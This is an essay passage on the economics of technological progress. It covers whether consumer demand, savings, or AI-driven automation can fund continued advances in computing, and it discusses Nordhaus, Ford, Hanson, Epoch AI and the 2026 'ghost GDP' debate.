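Naik thought real customers fell short even of this. His computer in the 1990s had a 270-megabyte hard disk that filled up with ordinary documents and a few games. By 2013 he had 500 gigabytes and seldom thought about space, although he stored films and a copy of Wikipedia. Many of his friends used far less than 120 gigabytes.

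His purchases of USB flash drives show the same pattern. In 2005 he paid about $50 for 128 megabytes, and in 2012 he paid $32 for two drives with 64 gigabytes between them. The price per gigabyte had fallen about 780-fold, and he bought 500 times as much storage for about two-thirds of the money. By the elasticity rule, his elasticity was 0.93. This is only one buyer and two purchases, but it shows how someone can buy far more as prices fall and still pay the industry less.

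He also explained why progress needs customers at every level of income. Suppose a product costs $10 to make and 30 people would pay $100 for it. The seller earns $2,700 from them, and cutting the production cost to $5 would add only $150. If 300 people would instead pay just $10, the seller earns nothing from them now but would earn $1,500 after the same cut. People who would pay only $1 provide no incentive, because even the cheaper version costs too much for them. Much of the fall in prices therefore depends on large groups of buyers who would pay somewhat less than existing customers, and a wide gap between one group and the next can stop that fall.

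Naik saw some truth in the argument that people wanted little extra storage only because other technologies were lagging behind, and that faster processors would lead to programs that needed bigger disks. But exponential growth would then require many technologies to advance together, and if any of them slowed down, demand for the others could weaken.

Several commenters were less worried. One observed that cheaper flash memory would also go into smartphones, and that many people would gladly pay $100 for a 1-terabyte solid-state drive. Another argued that wealth ultimately limits demand, so if people spend less on hard disks, they will spend more on something else, and research will shift to biotechnology or energy. As long as society as a whole keeps growing and investing, even ten years of reduced computer research would delay progress by only a year or two. Naik agreed that progress might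 stall and later resume, but he doubted that this would lead to runaway growth. He added that his essay was about the particular technologies on which people base their forecasts of a singularity.

What later happened in the memory market supports the commenters. The AI companies that drove up the price of flash chips in 2026 wanted them for a purpose that hardly anyone had in mind in 2014, so a survey at that time of what people would do with more storage could not have detected the demand. But that demand took more than a decade to appear and came from different customers, and a company with a large development cost to recover may not be able to wait that long.

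If people eventually had enough of everything, they would have nothing more to spend money on. In 1930 John Maynard Keynes predicted that technology would largely free people from economic cares, and that their main problem would be how to use their leisure. Nordhaus (2017) replies in *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity* that almost a century later there is no sign that people have had their fill of goods or leisure. The evidence so far supports Nordhaus, since people who tire of particular products have always found others to want.

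### Slow sectors as a drag on growth

The Yale economist William Nordhaus first circulated his paper in 2015, and the journal version, Nordhaus (2021), appeared in *American Economic Journal: Macroeconomics*. Like Quiggin, Nordhaus thinks the effect of computers on growth depends on substitution. People need food as well as information, and businesses also need labor, energy and materials. The effect therefore depends on how readily consumers and producers switch from these other things to information as it gets cheaper.

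On the demand side, Nordhaus imagines an economy that produces only information and handicrafts. Productivity grows fast in information and slowly in handicrafts, so information keeps getting cheaper relative to handicrafts. The elasticity of substitution is the percentage change in the ratio of the quantities people buy when the relative price changes by one percent. If it is below 1, handicrafts take up a growing share of spending, and the growth of total consumption falls toward the slow growth rate of handicrafts. This is a form of "cost disease", an idea the economist William Baumol developed while studying the performing arts.

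The drag on growth can be severe. Suppose that people start by dividing their spending equally between information and handicrafts, that productivity grows by 40 percent a year in information and not at all in handicrafts, and that the elasticity of substitution between them is 0.5. Total consumption at first grows by about 20 percent a year. By the time information has become a thousand times cheaper, it makes up only 3 percent of spending, and consumption grows by little more than 1 percent a year, even though productivity in information is still growing by 40 percent.

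FAI's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (2023) uses this effect to argue against forecasts that AI will make the world economy grow by 30 percent a year. Televisions have become cheap while health care and child care take up more of household budgets. Even work that machines can already do may remain expensive. Coffee machines do most of a barista's job, but a barista in Washington earns several times the average hourly wage in India because well-paid customers like to have a person pour their coffee. The essay also describes a pizzeria that invests its earnings in making pizza more efficiently. Eventually people tire of pizza and buy hamburgers, and what the pizzeria has learned may be of little use in making those.

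If the elasticity of substitution is above 1, spending instead shifts toward information, and the whole economy's growth rate approaches that of the information sector. Nordhaus calls this "Baumol's cost euphoria". It would mean rapid growth but not a singularity, because the economy could never grow faster than its fastest sector.

It would also be slow to arrive. Nordhaus gives the example of computers, which made up about 2 percent of spending in 2000 and became about 10 percent cheaper each year relative to other goods. With an elasticity of 1.25, their share would reach 2.6 percent after ten years, which is almost exactly what happened. This would raise the yearly growth of total consumption by only 0.06 percentage points. If the trend continued, computers would take about 150 years to reach half of all spending.

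Nordhaus compared changes in price with changes in spending across the American economy, using up to 90 categories of consumption since 1929. Over the full period, the categories whose relative prices fell fastest tended to lose a little of their share of spending. After 1990 they tended to gain a little, but this trend was weak enough to be due to chance. The overall effect was to slow consumption growth slightly, by about 0.1 percent a year.

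Information technology as a group did better, because its share rose as its prices fell, but individual categories varied widely. The table shows four categories from 1990 to 2012. The last column gives the elasticity that would explain the change in share if price were the only cause.

| Category | Yearly change in relative price | Yearly change in share of spending | Implied elasticity |
|---|---|---|---|
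| Internet access | −5.4% | +24.7% | About 5 |
| Information equipment | −21.1% | +4.7% | 1.2 |
| Video equipment | −11.1% | −1.8% | 0.8 |
| Photographic equipment | −3.2% | −6.1% | −0.9 |

Price was not the only cause. Households took up the internet because there was suddenly something to do there, not because it had become 5 percent cheaper. People spent less on cameras partly because their phones could take pictures. Nordhaus cites an estimate by Hal Varian, Google's chief economist, that the number of photographs taken worldwide rose twentyfold. Each extra photograph costs almost nothing, so camera makers gained little from the increase.

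A sector whose share of total spending is falling can still fund research, because its revenue may keep growing. If total spending grows by 3 percent a year and the sector's share shrinks by 1 percent a year, its revenue still grows by about 2 percent. That growth would pay for steady research but would be well below what Moore's law required.

### Nordhaus's tests for a singularity

Consumers buy only part of what the computer industry sells. Businesses bought 77 percent of the information technology sold in the United States in 2002, according to Nordhaus. His supply-side route to a singularity depends on how businesses use that technology.

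In this model, companies produce output with labor and "information capital", such as computers and software. If *α* is the share of capital in production, the growth rate of output is

*g*(output) = *α* × [*g*(technology) + *g*(capital)] + (1 − *α*) × *g*(labor)

If companies can easily replace labor with information capital (an elasticity of substitution above 1), *α* rises toward 1 as information capital gets better and cheaper. Slow-growing labor then stops limiting production. Because the economy can turn part of its output into more information capital, the growth rate keeps rising. The demand-side route lacks this feedback, since handicrafts and information both come from an input whose growth rate is set outside the model.

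Nordhaus ran a simulation with a constant labor force, technology that improves capital by 10 percent a year, and an elasticity of substitution of 1.25. Growth became extremely fast after about 70 years. Wages also rose extremely fast, although almost all income went to owners of capital.

In the model, people always save the same fraction of their income, and the savings buy new capital. Investment is therefore never limited by consumer demand, so the funding objection cannot arise. The model can show whether cheap computing would transform production if the money were available, but not whether sales would provide that money.

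Nordhaus then looked for signs of this process in American data, most of which ended between 2012 and 2015. He defined the singularity as the time when economic growth passes 20 percent a year. In his simulation, this happened when capital's share of income passed 80 percent.

| What an approaching singularity should produce | Result | Estimated date |
|---|---|---|
| An elasticity of substitution between capital and labor above 1 | Ambiguous | – |
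| Accelerating productivity growth | Negative | – |
| A rising share of income going to capital | Positive | About 2100, give or take 20 years |
| An accelerating rise in capital relative to output | Negative | – |
| A rising share of information capital in all capital | Positive | More than 100 years away |
| Fast productivity growth outside the computer industry, hidden by poor measurement | Negative | – |

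The elasticity of substitution between capital and labor matters most, but it remains uncertain. Recent studies that Nordhaus cites put it anywhere from 0.7 to 1.25. His own estimate for 1948 to 2014 is 1.08 if he assumes technology favors neither capital nor labor, and 0.66 if he allows for a steady trend toward one of them.

Productivity growth rose until the 1950s and later slowed, averaging about 1 percent a year from 2000 to 2014. Capital per unit of output had been falling slightly. But capital's share of income grew by almost half a percentage point a year after 2000, and Nordhaus extended that trend to get the date of 2100.

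The evidence from information capital's share of all private capital is mixed. Software and other intellectual property grew from 2.8 percent of the total in 1960 to 6.4 percent in 2012, but information-processing equipment, which includes computers, fell from 4.5 percent in 1990 to 3.7 percent in 2012. For computers alone, Nordhaus calculated an elasticity of 0.6 between 2000 and 2015, meaning that as computers got cheaper, businesses did not buy enough extra ones to maintain computers' share of capital. For software he found an elasticity of 1.25. Money for better hardware was thus growing more slowly than Kurzweil's long-run figure would imply, partly because businesses were putting more of their money into software.

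Nordhaus's test for poor measurement addresses the complaint that official statistics miss the benefits of new technology. If statisticians underestimated how much computers had improved, industries that use them, such as airlines, would show rapid productivity growth for no apparent reason. Nordhaus found productivity growth of about 8 percent a year in computers and electronics, but no general acceleration elsewhere. This counts against Kurzweil's defense for business computers, but less so for free services, which people use at home.

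Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. His tests are good evidence that one was not under way by 2015, but his projected dates are much less reliable. They depend on slow trends continuing for most of a century. A machine that could do most office work would change the elasticity of substitution, and Nordhaus acknowledges that there is no reason for it to stay constant.

### Growth figures from the AI boom

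Such a change may have begun. According to FAI's 2026 essay, some of the think tank's scholars regard systems like Claude Code, an AI programmer, as artificial general intelligence under looser definitions. Orders from AI data centers have probably also reversed the decline in computers' share of capital, which would bring one of Nordhaus's mixed results closer to what his theory predicts.

The growth figures were less dramatic. FAI found that by January 2026, growth in most quarters since President Trump's return to office had exceeded the 3.5 percent that Kurzweil once proposed. The essay's simple statistical model, fitted to growth since late 2020, was used to calculate how much growth might vary through 2027 if nothing fundamental changed. The 5 percent yearly rate that an OpenAI employee had predicted for 2027 fell within the normal range. Elon Musk had predicted double-digit growth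 within 12 to 18 months, but a single quarter at 10 percent would fall far outside that range.

Even a quarter like that would not show whether customers were paying for the acceleration. Building data centers adds to economic output as soon as the work is done, whoever pays for it and whether or not sales of AI services later cover the cost.

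## Whether automation removes the customers

People can respond to lower prices only if they have money to spend, and most get it from wages. If machines take over enough jobs, sales could fall even while products get cheaper and better, and companies would have less reason to pay for research. Martin Ford, who ran a software business, developed this argument during the recession of 2008 and 2009. In *The Lights in the Tunnel* (Ford, 2009), he calls it the "technology paradox" and compares it to a time traveler preventing his own birth.

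### Ford's technology paradox

Ford expects mass automation to come before the technologies that people associate with a singularity, such as truly intelligent machines and equipment that builds objects molecule by molecule. Automating routine work takes far less advanced technology, because many jobs consist of a fairly narrow set of tasks that a program may be able to do without general intelligence.

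The next step in Ford's argument is that displaced workers fail to find new jobs. He accepts that new jobs have always appeared in the past, because automation makes products cheaper and customers spend the savings on other things. Some of those things come from labor-intensive industries, which have to hire. He thinks this will stop once machines can also do the work in shops, restaurants and offices, since new industries tend to employ few people from the start. Beyond that "tipping point", he expects businesses to meet extra demand by buying machines.

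Consumer spending then falls by more than the lost wages, because people who still have jobs are afraid of losing them and save more. This discourages investors, because advanced technologies will cost trillions of dollars to develop and nobody will put up the money without expecting a large market for the results. Ford writes that technology "could essentially kill itself off", slowing sharply or even halting before it reaches the most advanced stages.

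Unlike the rest of the funding objection, this argument doesn't depend on short sales periods, because even products that sell for ten years could lose their buyers. Ford thinks governments can prevent this loss of customers by giving people another source of income.

Ford is probably right that automating routine work takes less advanced technology than a singularity does, but his argument also depends on a long gap between the two. Falling demand would have time to discourage investors over twenty years, but if the gap is only two years, they may already have paid for most of the research. The gap could be short for AI. Ford expected office workers to be among the first affected, and software that can do much of an office worker's job can probably do part of an AI researcher's job too.

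The last step is also in tension with Ford's prediction that weak consumer spending will push investment toward robotics and artificial intelligence, because these cut costs immediately. He lists this shift as one sign that his theory is coming true. A company with falling sales has less money for these technologies but more reason to buy them. Weak demand could therefore speed up the research that Ford expects it to stop, at least for a while.

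### Machines as customers

A critic on LessWrong objected that machines are consumers too, since they use fuel, electricity and raw materials that somebody has to buy. Ford replied in the same thread that unemployed people would not buy supplies for machines, and that ownership of the machines would pass to "a shrinking elite".

He also argued that such purchases are only intermediate consumption. When General Motors buys steel, that adds nothing to gross domestic product (GDP), and the value of the steel counts only when somebody buys the car. Consumer spending is about 70 percent of GDP, and a machine cannot do any of it. Businesses also invest, but in Ford's view only because they expect people to buy something later.

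This is correct for steel, which statisticians leave out to avoid counting it twice. But they count a company's new robots and data centers as investment. They even count an unsold car as an addition to the manufacturer's inventory. Sales between businesses can therefore keep output up for as long as businesses want to buy.

The line between consumption and production costs is partly a convention. Food that a plantation owner bought for enslaved workers would count as a production cost, like fuel for a tractor. If the workers were free and bought the same food with their wages, it would count as consumption. The farmers who grew the food would sell the same amount either way.

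The accounting cannot show how long businesses would keep buying. A robot maker can sell to a mine that supplies ore for more robots, but the owners of both must want something from the arrangement. Ford assumes that they want profits from a mass market, but they might want something else.

If AI systems controlled their own money and wanted films, cars and phones as much as people do, a growing population of them would support growing sales, just as a growing human population does. If their designers had instead given them the goal of curing cancer or building quantum computers, they would still buy chips, laboratories and electricity, and their suppliers would have no reason to care about the purpose.

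Some people already spend this way. Jeff Bezos has put part of his Amazon fortune into a rocket company, Blue Origin. If all rich people bought rockets instead of sports cars, different suppliers would benefit, but the economy would not collapse.

Jeff Bezos can spend his own fortune without expecting a profit, but if every large company did the same with its shareholders' money, share prices would crash and lenders would withdraw. AI systems working for companies that depend on investors would have to earn a return, which again raises the question of who would buy the final product.

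Still, the last step of Ford's argument fails if enough wealthy owners want advanced technology for its own sake. One of his examples is medicine that greatly extends life, which a small elite might be especially eager to fund. But such research would lack a mass market, and Anders Sandberg warns that a technology very few people can afford stays expensive and earns less.

According to this reply, the economy would survive, but Ford's critic granted that most people in it would be unemployed and probably rather poor.

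### Where the lost wages go

When a company stops paying wages, the money may instead go toward the machines, lower prices or profit. A simple example shows what must happen for total spending to hold up.

Suppose an economy produces $100 billion a year. Workers earn $60 billion and spend all of it. Owners earn $40 billion and spend half of it on consumer goods. Businesses invest the remaining $20 billion. Automation then cuts the workers' share of income from 60 to 20 percent. The table compares three possible results, assuming prices don't change.

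| $ billion a year | Before | Investment doubles | Investment stays the same | Government moves $40 billion from owners to workers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Wages | 60 | 20 | 10 | 20 |
| Profits before tax | 40 | 80 | 40 | 80 |
| Consumer spending | 80 | 60 | 30 | 80 |
| Investment | 20 | 40 | 20 | 20 |
| Total output | 100 | 100 | 50 | 100 |

If owners invest everything they don't consume, output stays at $100 billion even though consumer sales fall by a quarter. Research is a form of investment, so its funding could rise. Ford would ask why businesses should invest twice as much to serve a smaller consumer market. Some might, to cut costs or to build what rich owners want, but he has a point, because nothing guarantees that investment will rise by as much as consumer sales fall.

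If investment does not rise, output halves. Owners then earn the same $40 billion as before, even though automation has cut wages as a share of sales by two-thirds. In Ford's spiral, output would fall further because businesses would also cut investment in response to the slump.

Falling prices could soften the slump, since people with less money could still afford cheaper products. Ford answers that manufactured goods take up a fairly small part of household budgets, while housing and health care take up far more. He also notes that most digital products aren't free, even though they cost almost nothing to copy, because somebody owns the rights to them. Sellers need those rights to recoup their development costs.

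Some LessWrong commenters thought that people without jobs could live on dividends from robot companies. Others replied that few people have enough savings for this and that the price of living space could rise faster than the dividends. Share ownership would have to become much more equal before dividends could replace wages.

The transfer in the last column works just as well as higher investment, and it is the remedy Ford himself proposes. He wants governments to tax the gains from automation and pay people an income, with larger payments for those who continue their education. His only doubt is whether politicians will act in time. Sixteen years after President Clinton promised to reform American health care, Congress was still debating the reform, while the internet had gone in that time from a tool for universities to part of daily life.

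### A model in which machines undercut their market

*Robots Are Us*, a 2015 working paper by Benzell, Kotlikoff and colleagues, derives a result like Ford's from a formal model. It finds that smart machines can "undermine their customer base", so that more supply leads over time to less demand. In the model, companies make goods from capital and code. Programmers write the code, and other workers help to provide services. People work when young, save part of their pay, and live on their savings when old. Because wages adjust so that everyone has a job, automation does harm by lowering pay, not by causing unemployment.

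When code lasts longer, more of it accumulates. Suppose that programmers write 100 units of code in each period. The total settles at 200 units if half of all code is still useful in the next period, and at 500 if 80 percent is. Programmers earn more at first, because companies will pay more for code that lasts. But as the old code builds up, companies need less new code, and programmers' pay falls.

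When young people earn less, they save less, and their savings fund the next generation's capital. With less capital, the economy may eventually produce less than it did before the code improved. Benzell and colleagues find that everyone can be worse off in the long run, although carefully designed redistribution can prevent this. Forcing companies to make their technology open source can make the outcome worse.

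The result depends heavily on who saves. In the model, the old own the machines and code and spend their wealth on consumption before they die. This spending keeps up demand for a time but does not fund new machines. If owners reinvested most of their profits, as many rich people do, capital could keep growing while wages fell.

A simpler model by three of the same economists supports this reading. *Robots* (Sachs, Benzell and LaGarda, 2015) finds that more productive robots are more likely to harm young workers and later generations when the saving rate is low. In some versions of the model, a small improvement in robots leaves people worse off in the long run, but a large one leaves them better off. This counts against Ford's argument, because the improvements leading to a singularity would be very large.

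*Robots Are Us* gives a coherent reason why falling wages might reduce investment, but it does not show research stopping. The model assumes that code improves without anyone having to pay for it.

### Layoffs that reduce other companies' sales

The AI boom has prompted new models of the same worry. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) explains why companies might lay off workers even if they foresee that layoffs will destroy demand. A company that replaces a worker keeps all of the savings but bears only a small part of the lost sales, because the worker bought mostly from other companies.

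Let *w* be the wage for a job and *c* the cost of having AI do it. Workers spend a fraction *λ* of their income on the industry's products, and those who lose their jobs replace a fraction *η* of their income from new jobs or benefits. Each automated job then saves *s* = *w* − *c* and costs the industry sales of

*ℓ* = *λ*(1 − *η*)*w*

With *N* equal companies, the one that automates the job bears only *ℓ*/*N* of the loss. The table assumes a wage of $100, an AI cost of $30 and ten companies, and leaves out the cost of installing the AI.

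| For each automated job | Workers spend 50% in the industry and replace 30% of lost income | Workers spend 90% in the industry and replace 10% of lost income |
|---|---|---|
| Saving in labor costs | $70 | $70 |
| Sales lost by the industry | $35 | $81 |
| Sales lost by the company itself | $3.50 | $8.10 |
| Company's gain | $66.50 | $61.90 |
| Industry's gain or loss | +$35 | −$11 |

In the second case, each company gains by automating, whatever the others do, although all of them would earn more if none did. A monopolist would bear the whole $81, so it would not automate the job. In the first case, automation is also profitable for the industry as a whole, but companies automate too many jobs. If each further job is harder to automate than the last, ten companies will automate almost twice as many jobs as would be best for them jointly.

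The trap is clever and fairly convincing for one industry, but it threatens the whole economy only under strong assumptions. In the basic model, owners spend none of their profits on the industry's products. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also let owners spend some of their profits there, and find that the problem disappears if the share is large enough. The required share is half in the first case above, but in the second it is more than 100 percent, so owners' spending cannot solve the problem.

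Owners who buy another industry's products still support demand in the economy as a whole. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that a model with many industries would show a bigger problem, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all the others. But such a model would also have to include what owners and AI suppliers spend across industries, which raises sales.

They conclude that only a tax on automation would correct companies' incentives. A universal basic income would not, because it doesn't change how much a company gains by replacing a worker. Ford's paradox is about whether customers can afford new products, so it needs a less demanding remedy. A basic income would help even if companies kept automating too much.

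Banerjee and Wang (2026), in *The Reverse Big Push*, study service companies in one region that already use AI and must decide whether to keep their specialists. Specialists cost the same in good years and bad, but they let the company earn more from each sale. AI costs money only when there is work to do. A company therefore does better to keep its specialists when the market is busy and to automate their work when it is weak.

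Because local wages support local sales, the region can settle in either of two states. If every company keeps its team, the payrolls create enough demand to pay for the teams. If every company automates, demand is too weak for any company to rebuild its team alone. Where both states are possible, all the companies earn more with teams. Expectations can decide which state the region ends up in, and a temporary payment from automated companies to those with teams could bring the teams back. In Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas's model, by contrast, automation is each company's best choice whatever the others do, so the tax would have to continue for as long as lost wages reduced demand.

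Money leaves the region in this model because the AI supplier and some of the owners live elsewhere and spend it there. Money can't leave the world economy this way, so the model describes how a town can lose its customers better than it describes how the whole world can.

It also implies, contrary to Ford, that automation can increase the revenue that pays for better AI even as it impoverishes companies' customers. The supplier develops its AI only if the margin on usage will cover the cost of training, and automated companies spend a larger share of their sales on AI fees. Suppose that a region's companies pay 10 cents per dollar of sales when they have teams and 30 cents when they automate. If automation cuts their sales from $100 million to $60 million, the supplier's revenue still rises from $10 million to $18 million. Sales would have to fall by more than two-thirds before the supplier's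 revenue dropped below its original level.

### The "ghost GDP" scenario and its critics

In February 2026, the analysis firm Citrini Research and the investor Alap Shah published a fictional memo dated June 2028. In the preface, quoted in OODA Loop's *The 2028 Global Intelligence Crisis*, they call it "a scenario, not a prediction". In the scenario, as summarized by Lichtenberg (2026) in *‘Ghost GDP,’ a white-collar recession, and the death of friction*, AI brings record profits at first. Companies lay off white-collar workers, who hold half of American jobs and account for about three-quarters of discretionary spending. As sales weaken, companies cut costs with more AI, which leads to more layoffs. By June 2028, unemployment is 10.2 percent and the American stock market has fallen 38 percent from its peak.

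Citrini's term "ghost GDP" refers to output that appears in the national accounts but never reaches ordinary people, because "machines spend zero dollars on discretionary goods". The scenario resembles Ford's, but weak demand has the opposite effect on technology. Companies in Citrini's scenario respond to falling sales by buying more AI, so AI developers keep their revenue until those companies run short of money.

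Within days, the trading firm Citadel Securities published a rebuttal, *2026 Global Intelligence Crisis* (2026). It points out that if output rises, then consumption, investment, government spending or net exports must rise too, so output cannot keep growing while total demand collapses. This is a good objection to ghost GDP, but it does not rule out an ordinary slump in which output and demand fall together, as they did in the earlier table when investment stayed the same.

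Citadel Securities argues more convincingly that a lasting slump would require machines to replace nearly all labor, governments to do nothing, and businesses to find almost nothing worth investing in. There would also have to be enough computing power. Replacing office workers would take far more than companies use now, and the extra demand would raise the price of computing until people became cheaper than machines for some tasks.

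Krugman, in *When Extraterrestrials Attacked the Stock Market*, accepts that people who lose from AI will spend less, but expects others to spend more as prices fall and their real incomes rise. Streaming wiped out video rental stores within a few years, and he cannot think of any case where technology caused a general crisis by destroying an industry. The exception would be if the losers were so deep in debt that they had to cut their spending by much more than the winners increased theirs, but he sees no evidence of this. In Citrini's scenario, well-paid professionals do struggle to repay their mortgages, so the disagreement is partly about how many such people would lose their jobs at once.

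It is difficult to go further because Citrini does not use an explicit model of the economy, as Smith complains in *The Citrini post is just a scary bedtime story* (2026). According to Bloomberg's *Citrini Report Author Maps Out Playbook for Dealing With AI* (2026), Shah himself called for a tax on gains from AI to cushion job losses. Ford proposed something similar.

Wages might stagnate rather than collapse. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Citadel Securities demolishes viral AI doomsday essay*, describes the "Engels' pause", the economist Robert Allen's name for a period in the late eighteenth and early nineteenth centuries when British output per person grew but wages stagnated. Industrialists kept building factories throughout, which is evidence that investment can continue for decades without rising wages. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if wages collapsed, and British manufacturers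 could also sell to customers abroad.

### American jobs and pay in 2025 and 2026

Recent American unemployment data are a partial test of whether automation removes customers. The unemployment rate was 4.6 percent in November 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *The Employment Situation* (2025), and Citadel Securities reported 4.28 percent in February 2026. Neither figure shows mass unemployment, though the number of jobs barely changed between April and November 2025. The rate also leaves out people who have stopped looking for work and doesn't show whether people who found new jobs had to accept lower pay.

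Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas report that more than 100,000 technology workers were laid off in 2025, with AI cited as a main driver in more than half of the cases. In February 2026 the payments company Block cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff, and its chief executive, Jack Dorsey, said that AI had made many of those roles unnecessary. But job postings for software engineers were 11 percent higher than a year earlier, according to Citadel Securities, and work on data centers appeared to be increasing hiring in construction, though those construction jobs will end when the buildings are finished.

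The number of layoffs that companies attribute to AI is a poor measure of its effect on jobs. A company that hired too many people may prefer to blame AI when it cuts staff, which would inflate the count. The count also misses jobs that disappear when a company uses AI instead of replacing people who leave.

Labor's share of income fits Ford's account better. According to Lichtenberg, analysts at the Bank of America Institute wrote in February 2026 that recent productivity gains had been going to corporate profits while labor income fell steadily as a share of American GDP.

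Workers' total pay can rise even as labor's share of income falls. If total income grows by 3 percent in a year while labor's share drops from 50 to 49.5 percent, workers as a group still earn about 2 percent more. The share alone also doesn't identify the cause of the decline. It was falling long before companies used AI widely, and the rest of income includes rent, some taxes and the wearing out of equipment as well as profit. Because the computers in data centers soon need replacing, building more data centers can reduce labor's share without making anyone richer.

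These figures can't refute the paradox, because Ford expects the economy to look fairly normal until it reaches the tipping point. They do count against his timing. In 2009 he described four positions the economy might be in and bet that it was already close to the tipping point and would struggle to achieve sustained growth. Unemployment of 4.6 percent sixteen years later is hard to reconcile with that bet, though he also wrote that if he was wrong, it would most likely be about the timing.

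In the last step of the paradox, investors hold back as workers lose income. In February 2026, Citadel Securities put investment in AI at about $650 billion, or 2 percent of American GDP. Investors were still spending heavily on AI while labor's share of income was falling, even though AI might reduce that share further.

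## Money that does not come from consumers

The heavy investment in AI in 2026 shows that money for research doesn't have to come from past sales, contrary to the first premise of the funding objection. Governments or savers looking for a return might provide it. A developer might also need fewer sales if its own technology did the research.

### Hanson's slow and fast modes of growth

In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) asks what it would take for investment to make the whole economy grow extremely fast. In his model, capital is anything that helps make products people want, from a machine to a musician's skill. People can use capital to make products or to make more capital, for example through research.

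Technology determines which investment projects are possible. Investors fund the most profitable ones first and continue down the list until the next project pays too little to tempt them. The return they demand is

*r* = *p* + *ag*

Here *p* is their impatience, about 3 percent a year, which makes a dollar in 23 years worth half as much to them as a dollar today. *g* is the yearly growth of consumption per person, and *a*, about 1, measures aversion to risk. People who expect to be much richer next year want a high return for saving today, because an extra dollar will matter less to them then.

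Investors keep only a fraction *i* of what their projects yield, because other people copy the results or benefit in other ways. The economy grows by the total yield multiplied by *s*, the share of capital that people devote to making more capital. If the population grows at a rate *n* and *a* is exactly 1, these relations combine into

*s*/*i* = (*g* + *n*) / (*p* + *g*)

The ratio *s*/*i* is the savings rate relative to the share of the gains that investors keep. Hanson estimates that it was 68 percent in 1995, when the population was growing by 1.4 percent a year. The other rows of the table follow from the equation.

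| Savings ratio (*s*/*i*) | Return investors demand | Yearly growth per person |
|---|---|---|
| 68% (1995) | 5% | 2% |
| 80% | 8% | 5% |
| 90% | 16% | 13% |
| 95% | 32% | 29% |
| 99% | 160% | 157% |

The economy has been in the slow mode so far. Between 1750 and 1995 the savings ratio rose from 13 to 68 percent, but the return rose only from 3 to 5 percent. Better technology mainly led people to save more, and their impatience kept returns low. In the fast mode, the savings ratio is close to 100 percent and can hardly rise further. The world's wealth limits investment, and better technology raises returns and growth instead of savings. Hanson extended the historical trend and calculated that the economy might reach the fast mode around 2150.

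To bring about rapid growth sooner, a new technology would have to greatly raise the return on the worst project that investors still fund. Improving the best projects is not enough, because investors race to be first. Microsoft's operating system earned a fortune, but its rivals had also spent heavily hoping to win the same market. When people can see a great opportunity coming, they start earlier and spend more, until the expected return is no better than elsewhere. A technology that greatly improves a moderate number of projects may therefore have no effect on growth.

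The technology has to improve almost every kind of capital, because whatever it leaves out will become a bottleneck. In Hanson's example, even if generating electricity cost almost nothing, the economy would gain little at first, because most of what consumers pay is for transporting it. His model also requires that investment, on balance, benefit people other than the investors.

A company in this model can fund research before it has sold anything, as long as investors expect to earn the market return. But *g* is the growth rate of consumption, so the fast mode still depends on customers. At 29 percent a year, the average person's consumption would double in less than three years.

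Fast growth also makes long projects harder to fund. If investors demand 5 percent a year, a company that spends $100 million on research and waits ten years for its first revenue has to pay back $163 million. If they demand 32 percent, it has to pay back $1.6 billion. At 32 percent, it would have to pay back only $132 million if the product reached the market in one year. Investors in a fast-growing economy would therefore mind a short sales period less than a long development time.

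Hanson's conditions apply to the whole world economy. A single industry can grow much faster by attracting capital from other uses, as AI companies have done. Accelerating change across the economy would require an extremely broad technology. AI that could do most human jobs might be broad enough.

### AI workers bought with savings

Ege Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu of the research group Epoch AI examined that possibility in *Explosive Growth from AI Automation* (2023). They define explosive growth as a year in which world output is more than 30 percent above its previous peak.

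Businesses could spend part of their output on AI workers, which would produce still more output. Slow-growing human labor would then stop limiting the economy, as in Nordhaus's model of production.

This can produce explosive growth even if technology stops improving. In their simplest model, output grows by more than 30 percent a year if

*c* ≤ *s*^(10/7) × $150,000

where *c* is the cost of the computing needed to replace one worker and *s* is the share of output that people save and invest. The table shows the savings rate this requires at various costs.

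| Cost of an AI worker | Savings rate needed |
|---|---|
| $150,000 | 100% |
| $50,000 | 46% |
| $15,000 | 20% |
| $5,000 | 9% |

Erdil and Besiroglu themselves estimate that computers matching a human brain would cost $15,000, based on the price of AI chips in 2023 and a guess at how much computation the brain performs. Western countries have often saved 20 percent of their output. If the computers lost around 30 percent of their value each year, explosive growth would require a saving rate of about 40 percent, which some East Asian countries have reached. A higher estimate of the brain's computation raises the cost to $150,000, which would rule out explosive growth at 2023 prices. But the price of computing was halving roughly every two and a half years, and at that rate the cost would fall to $15,000 in a little over eight years.

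Research makes explosive growth more likely. Erdil and Besiroglu use estimates by Bloom and colleagues to calculate that a 1 percent increase in research effort eventually raises productivity by about 0.32 percent. If 1 percent more machines and AI workers also raise output directly by more than 0.68 percent, the total gain is more than 1 percent. Each round of reinvestment then brings a larger proportional gain than the last, so growth accelerates even though ideas are getting harder to find.

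Growth could be explosive for a while even if AI could do only nine-tenths of all tasks. People would then concentrate on the remaining tenth, and under moderate assumptions output would rise a hundredfold. If that took less than about 17 years, growth would average over 30 percent a year.

Erdil and Besiroglu weigh nine objections, including these:

- **Regulation.** Governments might restrict AI, but the economic and military rewards would be so large that Erdil and Besiroglu expect the controls to be as imperfect as those on nuclear weapons.
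- **Land and energy.** These limits must apply eventually, but they estimate that output could first grow about a hundredfold.
- **Slow automation.** Robots might take decades longer than office software. However, the last tasks to be automated bring the largest gains, because they remove the last bottlenecks.
- **Unreliable AI.** Companies might keep people in charge of important decisions if they cannot get AI to behave as intended, which would leave some tasks to slow-growing human labor.

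They judge each of these unlikely to prevent explosive growth, and think it very unlikely that unexpectedly difficult research would. Overall, they put the odds of widespread automation followed by explosive growth this century at about even. They warn against high confidence in this figure because it relies on applying growth models far outside the range in which economists have tested them.

In the model, savings rather than past sales pay for expansion, which answers part of the funding objection. Even the shrinking elite Ford describes could help fund it, since rich owners tend to save more. But if people save 20 percent of output, someone has to consume the other 80 percent, and that consumption also has to grow by 30 percent a year. Erdil and Besiroglu reply that giving everyone the living standard of a country's richest residents would raise output enormously without any new products.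 This is a good answer to the worry that people would run out of things to want, but not to Ford's worry that most of them would have no income.

The model also starts with AI that can already replace an average worker, and the savings rate does not show who would pay for the research that leads to such AI.

### Government purchases of the first chips

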